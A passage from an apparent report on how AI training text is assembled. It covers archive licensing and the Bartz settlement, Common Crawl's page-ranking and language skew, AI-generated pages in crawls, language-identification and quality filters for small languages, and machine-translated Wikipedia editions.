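Licence income has the least effect on preservation among the owners most likely to receive it. Reddit would keep its old posts for its advertising business even if nobody licensed them. The income could lead a struggling local paper or a failing platform to keep its archive, but these owners have less to offer a buyer and less time to negotiate. A platform that closes with a month's notice is unlikely to complete a sale first.

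Selling archives as training data also rewards owners for making their text scarce. Reddit and several news publishers, for example, have blocked the Internet Archive. An owner can therefore have a stronger reason both to keep its own files and to prevent anyone else from holding a copy. If the owner later goes out of business, the public is worse off than if the owner had never had anything to sell.

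Anthropic planned to "store everything forever" in its own library, but readers cannot use its scans. Losing one paper copy of a popular novel hardly matters. If a bulk purchase included the last copy of a book, however, its text would survive only in the company's files.

The payments are large compared with the cost of preservation. Reddit's "other revenue" for one quarter was about 1.6 times the Internet Archive's annual revenue, and the *Bartz* settlement would fund the Archive at its present size for about 55 years. Almost none of this money reaches libraries or archives, because they do not own the rights to most of what they keep.

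### Who has been paid

The eligibility rules for the *Bartz* settlement are the best guide to whose books earned money. A work needed an ISBN or an Amazon product number. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Publishers that sell in the United States are much more likely to meet these conditions than those that do not.

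These rules and the removal of duplicates reduced seven million copies to 482,460 works. PBS also mentions out-of-copyright books as a reason for the reduction. If there had been no duplicates, about 7% of the pirated books would have qualified. But the order lists 22 copies of six books by the three authors who sued. At that rate, the seven million copies would represent about 1.9 million works, of which about a quarter would have qualified. Successful books probably have more duplicates than most, so the true share is likely between these figures.

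Foreign owners could benefit from the settlement if they had registered in the United States. Bloomsbury, a British publisher, has 14,087 titles on the list. At half of $3,127 each, it would receive about $22 million. A novelist who published only in Indonesia or Nigeria would seldom have had a reason to register, and so would usually get nothing for a pirated book. Authors whose books are not on the list can still sue, but they would have to pay a lawyer or find one willing to take the case without charging upfront.

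Some American authors also lost out because their publishers had not registered their books. Macmillan has offered to compensate its affected authors. By default, authors and publishers of general books split each payment equally, while authors who hold all the rights keep the whole amount. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, is giving its share of about $1.2 million to the writers.

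The Norwegian national library's agreement with media companies remains the clearest example of payment for material in a language other than English. A market in which developers choose what to buy might not have produced it, because Norwegian has few speakers and its publishers have modest archives.

Nobody can sign a contract for an orphaned work, meaning one whose copyright owner can't be identified or found. In the Anthropic settlement, nobody claimed 41,970 of the listed works, though some of their owners may simply have missed the deadline. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund is divided among the claimed works. If every listed work had received an equal share, each would have earned about $2,855. About $120 million that would have gone to the unclaimed works therefore went to owners who had filed a claim.

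## How Common Crawl chooses pages and what it contains

Developers who don't buy archives can get billions of web pages free from Common Crawl. It picks about two billion pages a month from the many more it knows about, and the contents of its archive depend on how it chooses them. Baack describes the procedure in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, based on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main engineer in mid-2023.

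### One crawl from start to finish

Each crawl starts from CrawlDB, a database of known addresses that held 25 billion in August 2023. New addresses come from links on pages already in the crawl, from small crawls run only to find addresses, and from sitemaps. Volunteers have added more than 4,700 addresses in languages other than English, according to Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl. Companies such as the search engine start-up blekko used to donate lists of good addresses, but regular donations stopped in early 2015. Common Crawl has been able to extend the crawl by itself since autumn 2016.

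Common Crawl then ranks the sites, using its recent crawls to map which sites link to which. It reports that the map from June to August 2026 has 119.7 million registered domains and 2.5 billion links between them. A registered domain, such as example.org, can cover several hosts, such as news.example.org and shop.example.org. Each domain gets a score for its position in the map, and all its pages inherit that score.

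Software then raises the scores of addresses that are new or have not been visited recently, and lowers those of recent captures. It takes the highest-scoring addresses until it has filled the month's quota, so the score a page needs varies by month. A high-scoring domain is more likely to be in the crawl and to have more of its pages included. Staff can also adjust each host's page budget, the rank thresholds and the rules for deleting addresses, according to Paris and colleagues, who work at Common Crawl.

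A larger quota would let in more obscure sites. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach lower-ranked pages and that "you're going to get more junk".

The crawler then requests the pages, leaving out those that robots.txt forbids. Its machines are in the United States, so sites with several language versions tend to send them the English one. Some companies own large networks of interlinked spam pages that could trap a crawler for most of a month. Software does not detect these networks reliably, so staff watch the crawl and step in by hand.

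The August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August, and Common Crawl published it on the 24th. The page files total about 93 terabytes compressed, according to Common Crawl's announcement, but the plain-text version is about 6.4 terabytes, which fits on one large consumer drive.

### How the ranking works

The score that Common Crawl uses is harmonic centrality, which measures how few links a reader would have to follow to reach a site from the rest of the web. For a site x, it is

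H(x) = the sum of 1 / d(y, x) over every other site y that can reach x

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site with no path to x adds nothing.

Suppose three sites link to a newspaper, and two more sites are two links away from it. The newspaper scores

3 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 4

A village website has one site that links to it and another that is two links away, so it scores

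1 × 1 + 1 × ½ = 1.5

If the newspaper now links to the village website, every site that can reach the newspaper can reach the village website with one more click. If none of them could reach it before, the link adds 1 + 3 × ½ + 2 × ⅓, or about 3.2, to the village website's score. The score rises to about 4.7, which is higher than the newspaper's.

Links within a small group raise a site's score much less. If twenty village sites all link to each other and no outside site links to any of them, each scores 19. A site with a single link, from a page that a million sites can reach in two clicks, scores more than 333,000. A community that writes a lot but links mainly to its own sites will therefore rank near the bottom, even if its members read one another's sites every day.

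PageRank, the measure Google built its search engine on, gives more weight to links from important sites. Harmonic centrality counts all sites equally and uses only their distance from the site being ranked. Common Crawl's staff told Baack that harmonic centrality is better at avoiding spam. Neither measure uses a site's number of readers or the quality of its text.

Sites tend to keep their rank. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared hosts' ranks in a map from early 2024 with their ranks in later maps, up to about 15 months on, and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the map has since lost more than half its links. The map for November 2025 to January 2026 had 6.1 billion links between domains, and the map for June to August 2026 had 2.5 billion, with nearly the same number of domains. A site that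 depended on one or two links for its score could have lost most of that score.

### A stable core and a changing shell

The urn model used earlier to estimate coverage assumes that a crawler is equally likely to capture any page. In July 2026, Paris and colleagues tested this assumption on 51 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of pages. They measured how much two crawls overlap and how many different domains a series of crawls collects. If all domains were alike, both measurements would give the same coverage and survival rate. The results clearly differed, because overlap depends mostly on domains that appear in crawl after crawl, while the total depends mostly on domains captured for the first time.

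The two results came much closer when the team divided the domains into a core, which every crawl captures and which never disappears, and a shell of domains that come and go. If κ is the core's share of all domains, c the chance that a crawl captures a given shell domain, and α the share of the shell that survives from one crawl to the next, then

overlap after t crawls = κ + (1 − κ) · c · α^t

Both measurements gave a κ of about 0.4, and the team estimates c at about 0.78. If α were 0.9, for illustration, 82% of a crawl's domains should reappear in the next crawl and 53% in the twelfth after it. After five years of monthly crawls, the overlap would level off at 40%, whereas without a core it would fall to almost nothing.

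The 40% is a round figure. Each crawl contains the whole core but only part of the shell, so the core should make up about 46% of the domains in any one crawl, and the overlap should level off there. The model describes behaviour and is not based on a list of permanent domains, and some core domains will eventually close.

The results mean that whether a site at the edge of the link network appears in a corpus depends partly on which months the developer downloads. A developer who uses one crawl will miss many shell sites that combining ten would include. Even with a core in the model, the two measurements disagreed about c, which the team takes as a sign that the shell is not uniform. The outermost sites probably have a lower chance than the average of 0.78. The model leaves out domains that the crawler has never found.

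A domain can count as captured when the crawler fetches just one of its pages, so a site that is in every crawl can still have a different selection of pages each time. When the team applied the same model to individual pages in the crawls of German academic websites, the core was only about 6%. That project uses a different crawler, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the 1% of domains with the highest PageRank had 29% of the crawl's pages with usable text in August 2026. The other 99%, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, had 71%. The average domain in the top 1% therefore had about 41 times as many of these pages as the average domain outside it. Part of this difference is natural, because a university has more pages than a hair salon.

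### Size, languages and regions

The November 2026 crawl has 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. The August crawl has 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts and 33.1 million registered domains, or about 65 pages per domain. About a third of its addresses were new to Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) gives 2.61 billion pages from 38.5 million domains, so the August 2026 crawl had 18% fewer pages and 14% fewer domains.

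Nobody can say what share of the web this is. In the mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, someone who had worked on blekko's crawler recalls trying to measure how good its choices were, "without any success". Sites can generate endless addresses, and it is unclear whether a crawl should include every out-of-stock product on Amazon. Even for a single site, Common Crawl can calculate the share directly only if the site publishes an accurate sitemap.

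The share of pages in English depends on how one counts pages with more than one language. *The uneven rise* uses labels from Common Crawl's language detector, which can name up to three languages per page. Among pages with usable text in August 2026, 35.9% were only in English, 25.0% combined English with another language, 37.3% had no English, and 1.7% had no label. English was therefore on about 61% of pages. Common Crawl's official table counts only the first language the detector returns for each page.

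Some languages with tens of millions of speakers have only a tiny share of pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a report that software compiled from the official table for August 2026, gives Gujarati 0.0127% of pages and Amharic 0.0046%. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers and Amharic about 35 million. The representation ratio, a language's share of pages divided by its share of the world's people, is about 0.016 for Gujarati and 0.011 for Amharic. English has roughly 390 million native speakers, just under 5% of the world's people, so its English-only pages alone give it a ratio above 7. English has more than 400 times as many pages per native speaker as Gujarati. These figures also treat every page as the work of native speakers.

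Keenable counts 122 language codes that each have less than 0.1% of pages, and gives a preliminary estimate that 1.7 billion people speak these languages natively. Readers cannot check the total, because Keenable's table has speaker numbers for only seven of the 122, which add up to about 114 million people. The threshold is also the same for every language, although a share below 0.1% can be proportionate for a language with fewer than about 8 million speakers, or 0.1% of the world's people. The language detector makes frequent mistakes with small languages, which adds to the uncertainty.

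Domain endings roughly indicate where pages come from. The table compares Common Crawl's yearly figures, which run to March 2026, with approximate shares of world population.

| Domain ending | 2012 (%) | 2015 (%) | 2018 (%) | 2026 (%) | World population (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia | 22.8 | 4.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 9 |
| Asia | 2.8 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 59 |
| South America | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5 |
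| North America | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Oceania | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Africa | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 19 |
| .com and .net | 61.3 | 76.5 | 54.5 | 45.0 | – |
| .org, .edu, .gov and .mil | 6.9 | 15.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 | – |
| Other | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | – |

Common Crawl has about 49 times as many pages from Europe's country-code domains as from Africa's, although Africa has about twice as many people. The Czech domain, .cz, has 1.1% of pages, nearly twice as many as all the African country-code domains together. These figures overstate the gap in what people write, because many African publishers use .com, as nearly all American ones do. A few small countries also sell addresses under their domains to companies abroad.

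### Is the skew the crawler's or the web's?

Common Crawl seems to be mostly European and English because the web is, and the crawler's choice of pages seems to add little skew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a sample of a billion tokens from the September 2025 crawl with the million websites that Chrome users visit most. Of the popular sites, 50.5% were mainly in English, 6.2% in Japanese and 6.0% in Spanish. The crawl had more German pages and fewer pornographic ones, but was otherwise similar in language and subject.

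W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* also finds English on about half of websites, 49.5% in August 2026. Daniel Pimienta, who studies languages on the internet, disputes estimates of this kind and puts the share of English much lower. One difficulty is that a survey's software may receive only the English version of a site that exists in ten languages, so the survey misses the other nine. Common Crawl's crawler has the same problem, so the two sources could agree and both be wrong.

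The comparison with popular sites has other limits. Few people in mainland China use Chrome, so the list has too few Chinese sites. More importantly, the list has only a million sites, while one crawl includes 33 million domains. Popular sites usually have many links pointing to them, so the list leaves out most of the sites with few links, for which the ranking matters most. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the crawler treats a little-known Amharic blog as well as a little-known English one.

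Common Crawl's own history is better evidence that the crawler affects which pages are collected. European domain endings fell from 22.8% of pages in 2012 to 4.7% in 2015 and were back at 25.8% by 2018. The European web did not shrink and regrow that much in six years, so the change probably came from how Common Crawl found pages. The low years coincide roughly with the period when it relied on donated addresses, and the recovery began in 2016, when it started to find its own. A developer who trains on the crawls of 2013 to 2015 gets a much more American web than one who trains on recent crawls.

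In a later, smaller swing, the share of pages from .uk sites fell from 2.4% in 2021 to 0.8% in 2023, then rose to 2.1% in 2024. Brazil's and Australia's shares also fell by more than half and then recovered, while Germany's hardly changed. Sites in the three affected countries mostly use two-part endings, such as .co.uk and .com.br, so the crawler may have treated many unrelated sites as one and given them a single crawl budget. This explanation is a guess, but a change in the three countries' webs themselves is much less likely.

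Ranking by links also narrows the selection. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages in a sample from early 2024. When it visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality, its pages came from 223 top-level domains (the last part of an address, such as .org or .ke), compared with 422 when it visited hosts in random order. Real crawls are much larger and give extra weight to new addresses, so the loss in practice is probably smaller.

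Baack also considers the effect of crawling from American machines, and concludes that the crawl is neither a copy of the internet nor a representative sample of it. In December 2024, Common Crawl acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Its staff want more variety in languages and regions, and the shares of Asia, South America and Africa have all grown since 2018.

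The evidence suggests that a crawler with no preferences would still collect mostly English and European pages, because most of the sites people visit and link to are English or European. But the crawler's settings can raise or lower a country's share several-fold.

### AI-written pages in the crawl

*The uneven rise* estimates that 24% of Common Crawl pages with usable text in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls dating from January 2019 onward. They ran one detection program on all the pages and a second on the English ones, then corrected the results using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare.

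| Group of pages, August 2026 | Share with AI text (%) |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8 |
| English and another language | 20.2 |
| No English | 17.0 |
| .com | 29.5 |
| .org | 14.6 |
| .edu | 6.1 |
| .gov | 5.8 |
| Most-linked domains (top 0.001% by PageRank) | 11.6 |
| Least-linked domains (bottom 90%) | 27.5 |

The differences between languages remain when the researchers compare pages of the same length, domain type and link position. These differences are less certain than the ones between domain types, because only one program checked the non-English pages, and such programs make more mistakes in some languages than in others. The 17% is an average over all other languages, so it doesn't show the rate for any single language, such as Amharic or Gujarati.

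If a developer could remove every page with AI text, the English-only share of the remaining pages would fall from 35.9% to about 32%, and the share with no English would rise from 37.3% to about 41%. Perfect removal is not possible, and it would also discard pages that people wrote themselves and then asked AI to correct, which people writing in a second language have more reason than most to do.

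The two least-linked groups of domains, which the crawler already neglects, account for 79% of the rise in AI text since December 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Crawling more obscure sites would add more local writing, but also more AI text per page than well-linked sites have. This gives some support to the director's expectation of junk at lower ranks.

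### Sampling each site before crawling it

In October 2026 Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, proposed a different way to divide the budget. The crawler would fetch three pages from each host, use a classifier to score their usefulness for training, and then crawl the best-scoring hosts in depth.

The idea works if pages on the same host resemble each other. Ostendorff scored about three million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers that developers use to filter training text, and found that roughly half of the variation in scores was between hosts. The scores of three sampled pages correlated only moderately (0.53) with those of the host's other pages, but that was enough to guide the budget. In his simulations, the method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling every host to the same depth, though the advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Choosing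 hosts by harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many as choosing them at random, depending on the classifier.

A small example with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. Two hosts have 200 known pages each, and 60% of the pages are useful on the first host and 5% on the second. A crawler that can fetch 200 pages gets about 65 useful ones if it takes 100 from each host. If it samples three from each and takes the other 194 from the first host, it gets about 118.

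Ostendorff also checked how Common Crawl now chooses which pages to fetch. Across 5.7 million hosts in the crawl of February and March 2024, the share of a host's known pages that the crawler had fetched was almost unrelated to their quality (correlation −0.08). Assuming that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, he estimates that the crawler knew the addresses of 58 million good pages that it didn't fetch. About 62% of them were on 6.5% of the hosts, and many belonged to national and regional news publishers and to scholarly repositories. Sites ending in .uk had 23% of the missed pages, which fits the low British share around that time.

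At an assumed 1,000 tokens per page, 58 million pages come to 58 billion tokens, less than 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. The benefit would be larger for a single country's news or one field of research. But the crawler had already fetched nearly every page it knew of on most hosts, so a deeper crawl would add little there. Any missing text is at addresses Common Crawl has not discovered. A host that the classifier scores poorly may link to such addresses, so skipping it could make discovery worse.

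The method could also harm languages that are already scarce. It measures quality by a classifier's score, and for most of the study Ostendorff used classifiers trained on English examples. Their scores also conflict. One from the DCLM project gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while one from Nvidia's Nemotron project gave English hosts the higher scores.

Suppose the second host in the example is in Gujarati, and 60% of its pages are useful but the classifier recognises only 5%. The crawler would take three pages from it instead of 100. If a developer's filter makes the same mistake, another developer can go back to the crawl and filter it differently, but nobody who relies on Common Crawl has the pages that the crawler never fetched. Ostendorff warns of this risk. He suggests monitoring coverage by language and type of content, and keeping part of the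 budget for wider exploration, though he has not yet tried either measure or run the method on a live crawl.

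## Small languages: what filters discard and what collecting projects add

Developers filter the pages Common Crawl fetches to keep text that is good enough to train on. These filters make more mistakes in low-resource languages, which have little digital text however many people speak them. A few projects collect text in these languages directly from speakers, libraries and newspapers.

### Extracting and labelling the text

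Suppose a radio station in northern Ghana posts its news in Dagbani, a language of the region, on a site with English menus. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps such a page would go through to enter the dataset of the same name, Hugging Face's collection of non-English web text. The dataset draws on 96 Common Crawl releases from 2013 to April 2024 and contains text in 1,868 combinations of a language and a script.

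Filtering software first drops sites on a blocklist of adult web addresses and extracts the readable text from each remaining page's HTML. If it keeps the English menus around a short Dagbani bulletin, the extracted text may be mostly English. Very long pages may already be missing their ends, because Common Crawl cut off files at 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since (Common Crawl, 2026).

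A classifier then labels the language. Most classifiers fast enough for web text compare short sequences of letters with their training examples. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2 from text that an earlier classifier had not marked as English. This excluded the roughly 40% of all documents that scored at least 0.65 for English, which could include a Dagbani page with a lot of English around it. A second classifier, GlotLID, labelled the rest. It has labels for about 1,880 languages and gives each label a confidence score.

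A classifier can't identify a language it has no label for, so it rejects the text or assigns it to another language. Common Crawl labels its own crawls with CLD2, which can identify 160 languages. In September 2025, Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) listed 42 languages whose lists of websites needed review by native speakers, including seven that CLD2 could not identify, among them Cornish and Sardinian.

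Developers usually discard pages with low confidence scores. Google's multilingual corpus mC4 kept pages that scored above 70%, whatever the language. But classifiers are less confident about some languages than others, especially those with a close relative, so a single limit removes more good text from some than from others. Penedo and colleagues set a limit for each language instead:

limit = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

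If pages labelled Dagbani had a median score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the minimum score for keeping a page would be 0.45, one standard deviation below the median. For Swahili, the best test model was trained on pages scoring at least about 0.3, a limit that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. Some of the removed pages were probably real Swahili, since a page that mixes languages can score low.

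### How a small error rate swamps a small language

Suppose a collection has a billion English pages, roughly as many as one Common Crawl release, and 100,000 pages in a small language. The classifier finds all 100,000 but also gives the small language's label to 0.1% of the English pages:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 wrong pages

The small language's set now has ten times as much noise as text, so only about 9% of its pages are real. For a language with 100 million real pages, the same million errors would make up about 1% of the set.

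| English pages mislabelled | Wrong pages | Real pages | Real share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 91% |

The first row is realistic for some languages. Penedo and colleagues report that when a small language is closely related to a large one, false matches sometimes make up more than 90% of the small language's data.

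Developers can clean such a set, but they lose real text in the process. Say a confidence limit removes 90% of the wrong pages in the first row and 20% of the real ones, which leaves 100,000 wrong and 80,000 real. A second filter then removes 90% of the remaining wrong pages and 5% of the real ones. The set is now 88% real, but the language has lost 24,000 of its 100,000 pages. (All these rates are invented.)

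FineWeb2's second filter uses a list, for each language, of words that are common in that language and rare in others. In about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. For those languages, Penedo and colleagues removed these documents unless the web address included a hint such as the language's name or code. In a manual check of three languages, precision, the share of the remaining text that was really in the language, had risen by almost 30% for some. But some lists, such as those for English-based pidgins, were too short and strict, and a short bulletin made up mostly of names and places could easily fail the test.

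### How well classifiers do on web text

Developers have mostly tested language classifiers on clean text, such as professional translations. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested them on web pages. More than 80 annotators, most of them native speakers who work on language technology, highlighted the parts of each page that were in their language. The researchers split the results into 373,230 lines in 109 languages and language varieties. They paid the annotators no wages, but offered authorship of the paper to anyone who annotated at least 100 documents, or all the available ones for languages with fewer.

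They then ran eight classifiers on CommonLID and five other test sets. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (the share of a language's lines that the classifier finds) on a scale from 0 to 100. FLORES+ is a set of professional translations. Each score covers only the languages the classifier has labels for.

| Classifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID | CommonLID languages it covers |
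|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

All eight language identification models did worse on web text. If languages that a model has no label for are scored as zero, GlotLID's score falls from 94.2 to 60.4, though it is still the best of the eight on CommonLID.

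Part of the drop comes from the test itself. The two sets cover different languages, and CommonLID has more of the difficult ones. Its average weights every language equally, but four languages have only one line each, so one wrong answer can reduce the score for any of those four to zero. The lines average 216 characters, while developers usually label whole pages, which give a classifier more text. For many languages the researchers found only one annotator, so they could not check whether speakers agreed.

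CommonLID also makes the classifiers look better than they are, because the researchers used existing classifiers, including three of the eight, to find pages for the annotators. Pages that none of those classifiers recognised are therefore missing. Some speakers had little to do during the annotation sessions because the classifiers had found so few pages in their language.

The older scores were also inflated. For many rare languages, most of GlotLID's training text is the Bible, so Bible verses are an easy test. GlotLID scored 93.0 on them, but the text in a Dagbani news bulletin or football forum is very different.

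On the combined test sets, GlotLID wrongly gave each label to an average of 0.006% of the lines from other languages. At that rate, the example above would have 60,000 wrong pages and 100,000 real ones. The average includes the easy Bible text, so the rate on web pages is probably higher.

General AI models did not solve the problem of identifying languages. In a smaller test across 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID scored 90.0, even though GPT-5 needs far more computing power. The gap was wider for African languages, where GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6.

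Burchell (2026) writes in *CommonLID Update* that the benchmark now has a public leaderboard with nine systems. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that a new version of OpenLID matches or beats its predecessor and GlotLID on precision, and that combining its top answer with GlotLID's gives the highest precision. Common Crawl hopes to use the annotations to train a small classifier that would help it choose pages while it crawls.

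### Removing duplicates and scoring quality

If the Dagbani bulletin gets the right label, it next goes through deduplication. Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and estimates how many of them two documents share. Let s be the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different sequences in the two documents together. With their settings, the chance that the software treats the two as duplicates is

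chance = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two documents that share half of their sequences have a 5% chance of being matched. The chance is 56% if they share 70% of their sequences and 92% if they share 80%. The software keeps one document from each group of matches.

Deduplication works well for copied news stories, but it can also remove short texts that follow a formula. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Wikipedia in Pangasinan, a Philippine language. Its articles on different regions repeat the same sentences with a new name, population and area. A deduplication filter removes them as near copies, along with the facts that differ. A radio station's weekly market prices would have the same problem.

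The method also depends on finding where words begin and end, which many scripts don't mark. When a language had no software for this, Penedo and colleagues used a tool made for a related language, so the five-word sequences may be wrong in some languages.

After filtering, one project repeated some documents up to ten times, because moderately copied text tended to be better than text that appeared once or thousands of times. The repetition improved the project's test models. With this method, a page nobody reposted usually counts once, while an article that several sites copied may count many times.

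The quality rules check features such as word length, repetition and the share of lines ending in punctuation. Rules made for English fail in other languages, since words are much shorter in Chinese and longer in German. Penedo and colleagues adjusted most of the limits by comparing pages with each language's Wikipedia, or with GlotLID's training text if the language has no Wikipedia. One of their methods sets the limits to remove the most extreme 10% of the reference text.

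They also required each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words. For some languages, the first lists of common words were full of English, because the Wikipedia they came from contained so much of it. The test may also wrongly reject a forum whose members use their own spellings, because the word lists are based on encyclopaedia entries and Bible verses.

Some developers add a classifier that scores educational value. Research cited by Common Crawl found that putting documents into Wikipedia's format changed the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them, so its scores evidently depend on layout as well as content.

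Penedo and colleagues tested these choices by training small models in nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu. They did not have the computing power or the evaluation tasks to test the other languages, so they ask speakers to check the results in their own languages.

### What auditors have found

In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited Google's C4 corpus and found that its list of banned words had removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minority groups. In 2022 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues examined 205 single-language corpora from multilingual datasets and found many wrong language labels and some corpora with no usable text. The same year, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a quality filter like the one used for GPT-3 on American school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas.

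Newer collections adapt their filters to each language. FineWeb2 does this with statistics, as described above. *DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses software that gives each document eight scores, including its length, its repetition and the classifier's confidence in its language, and removes documents with unusual combinations of scores rather than applying fixed limits. The resulting collection contains 8.63 billion documents in 2,282 languages.

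The approach assumes that most of the text in a set is good. If 90% of a set is mislabelled English, the pages that are really in the language may be the unusual ones. One of the eight scores measures how predictable the text is, using a model trained on the language's Wikipedia. In languages without such a model, every document gets the same default value, so the score cannot separate good text from bad. Nearly half of the documents come from FineWeb2, so that half lacks whatever FineWeb2's filters removed.

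A dataset can cover many languages but contain very little text in some of them. Of FineWeb2's 1,868 sets, 642 have 100 or fewer documents and only 203 have at least 10,000. In 70% of the sets, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a set would learn the language mainly from translated scripture and encyclopaedia entries.

Even in medium-sized languages, web corpora have defects that general filters miss. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an AI model tools to search the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 and asked it to find systematic defects. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing where they came from.

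The largest defect was a network of machine-generated pages on free hosting services. It accounted for 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and at its peak in early 2023 it supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl. The speaker judged 74% of the sampled pages from this network defective, compared with 8% of randomly chosen pages. Czech pages labeled as Slovak were a much smaller problem. The rule that selected them matched 0.12% of documents, and about half of the sampled matches were defective. FineWeb2's word-list filter had not been applied to Slovak.

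Each search cost less than $3, and the resulting tests scan the whole Slovak set in under a second. Reading every document with the same AI model would have cost between $12,000 and $90,000. Simply showing the model 300 documents with low language scores led to more confirmed defects than any search, at less than half the price. Both methods needed a native speaker, who rejected one of the seven findings. For a language that AI models barely understand, the model's suggestions would be worse and the speaker's work more important.

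### Wikipedias full of machine translation

Wikipedia is one of the main references for language classifiers and quality filters, so errors in a small edition also affect those tools. Tatariya and colleagues applied basic web filters to every edition except English. The filters removed 29% of the documents and 12% of the characters. Removing exact duplicates alone cut almost 60% of the documents in the Yorùbá edition, and many of the duplicates contained only the word for "reference". The edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language, has 6.1 million articles. Bots created an estimated 99% of them, and the filters removed 80%.

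Machine translation is harder to detect because each article is different. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles in several languages for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool had created them. It found such signs in 13.3% of the articles overall and 41.5% of those in Swahili. People may have corrected some of those translations, so the percentages don't show how many articles contain errors.

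MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports higher figures for uncorrected text. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of northern Canada, and found that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated portions.

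The article describes a loop in which AI models learn a language from bad translations and people then use the models to add more bad translations. It reports that in 2020 Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training data for AI translation of some African languages, including Yorùbá and Shona. Researchers found in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 low-resource languages. These figures show that errors on Wikipedia can reach models, but they don't measure how much worse the models became.

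The best-known case is the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took charge of it. He began by deleting almost everything, according to the opening of an article that Pam (2025) reposted. On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. Its reasons, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, were that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, that most articles were short or unintelligible, and that machine-made nonsense could misrepresent the language. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia develops new editions.

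Eurac Research's *Greenland* links the state of the edition to the wider marginalisation of Greenlandic. Greenlandic is Greenland's only official language, yet Danish remains central. People can use either language in court, but legal documents are often in Danish.

Closing the edition stops new errors from appearing there, but Common Crawl's old files may still contain the deleted articles. In a September 2025 crawl of more than two billion pages, CLD2 labelled only about 20,000 (0.0009%) as Greenlandic. A thousand bad articles would make up about 5% of a set that size.

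Better text in Greenlandic exists. Polar Journal's *greenlandic ai translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) reports that the newspaper Sermitsiaq has published every article in both Greenlandic and Danish since 1958, and that the company Media Catch built an AI translator for it. By law, all government texts also appear in both languages. Translation software learns from paired texts like these. Polar Journal has also reported that within a few months ChatGPT and similar models became able to produce high-quality translations of Greenlandic. If so, the bad Wikipedia articles did not prevent the models from improving.

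### Asking speakers for websites and text

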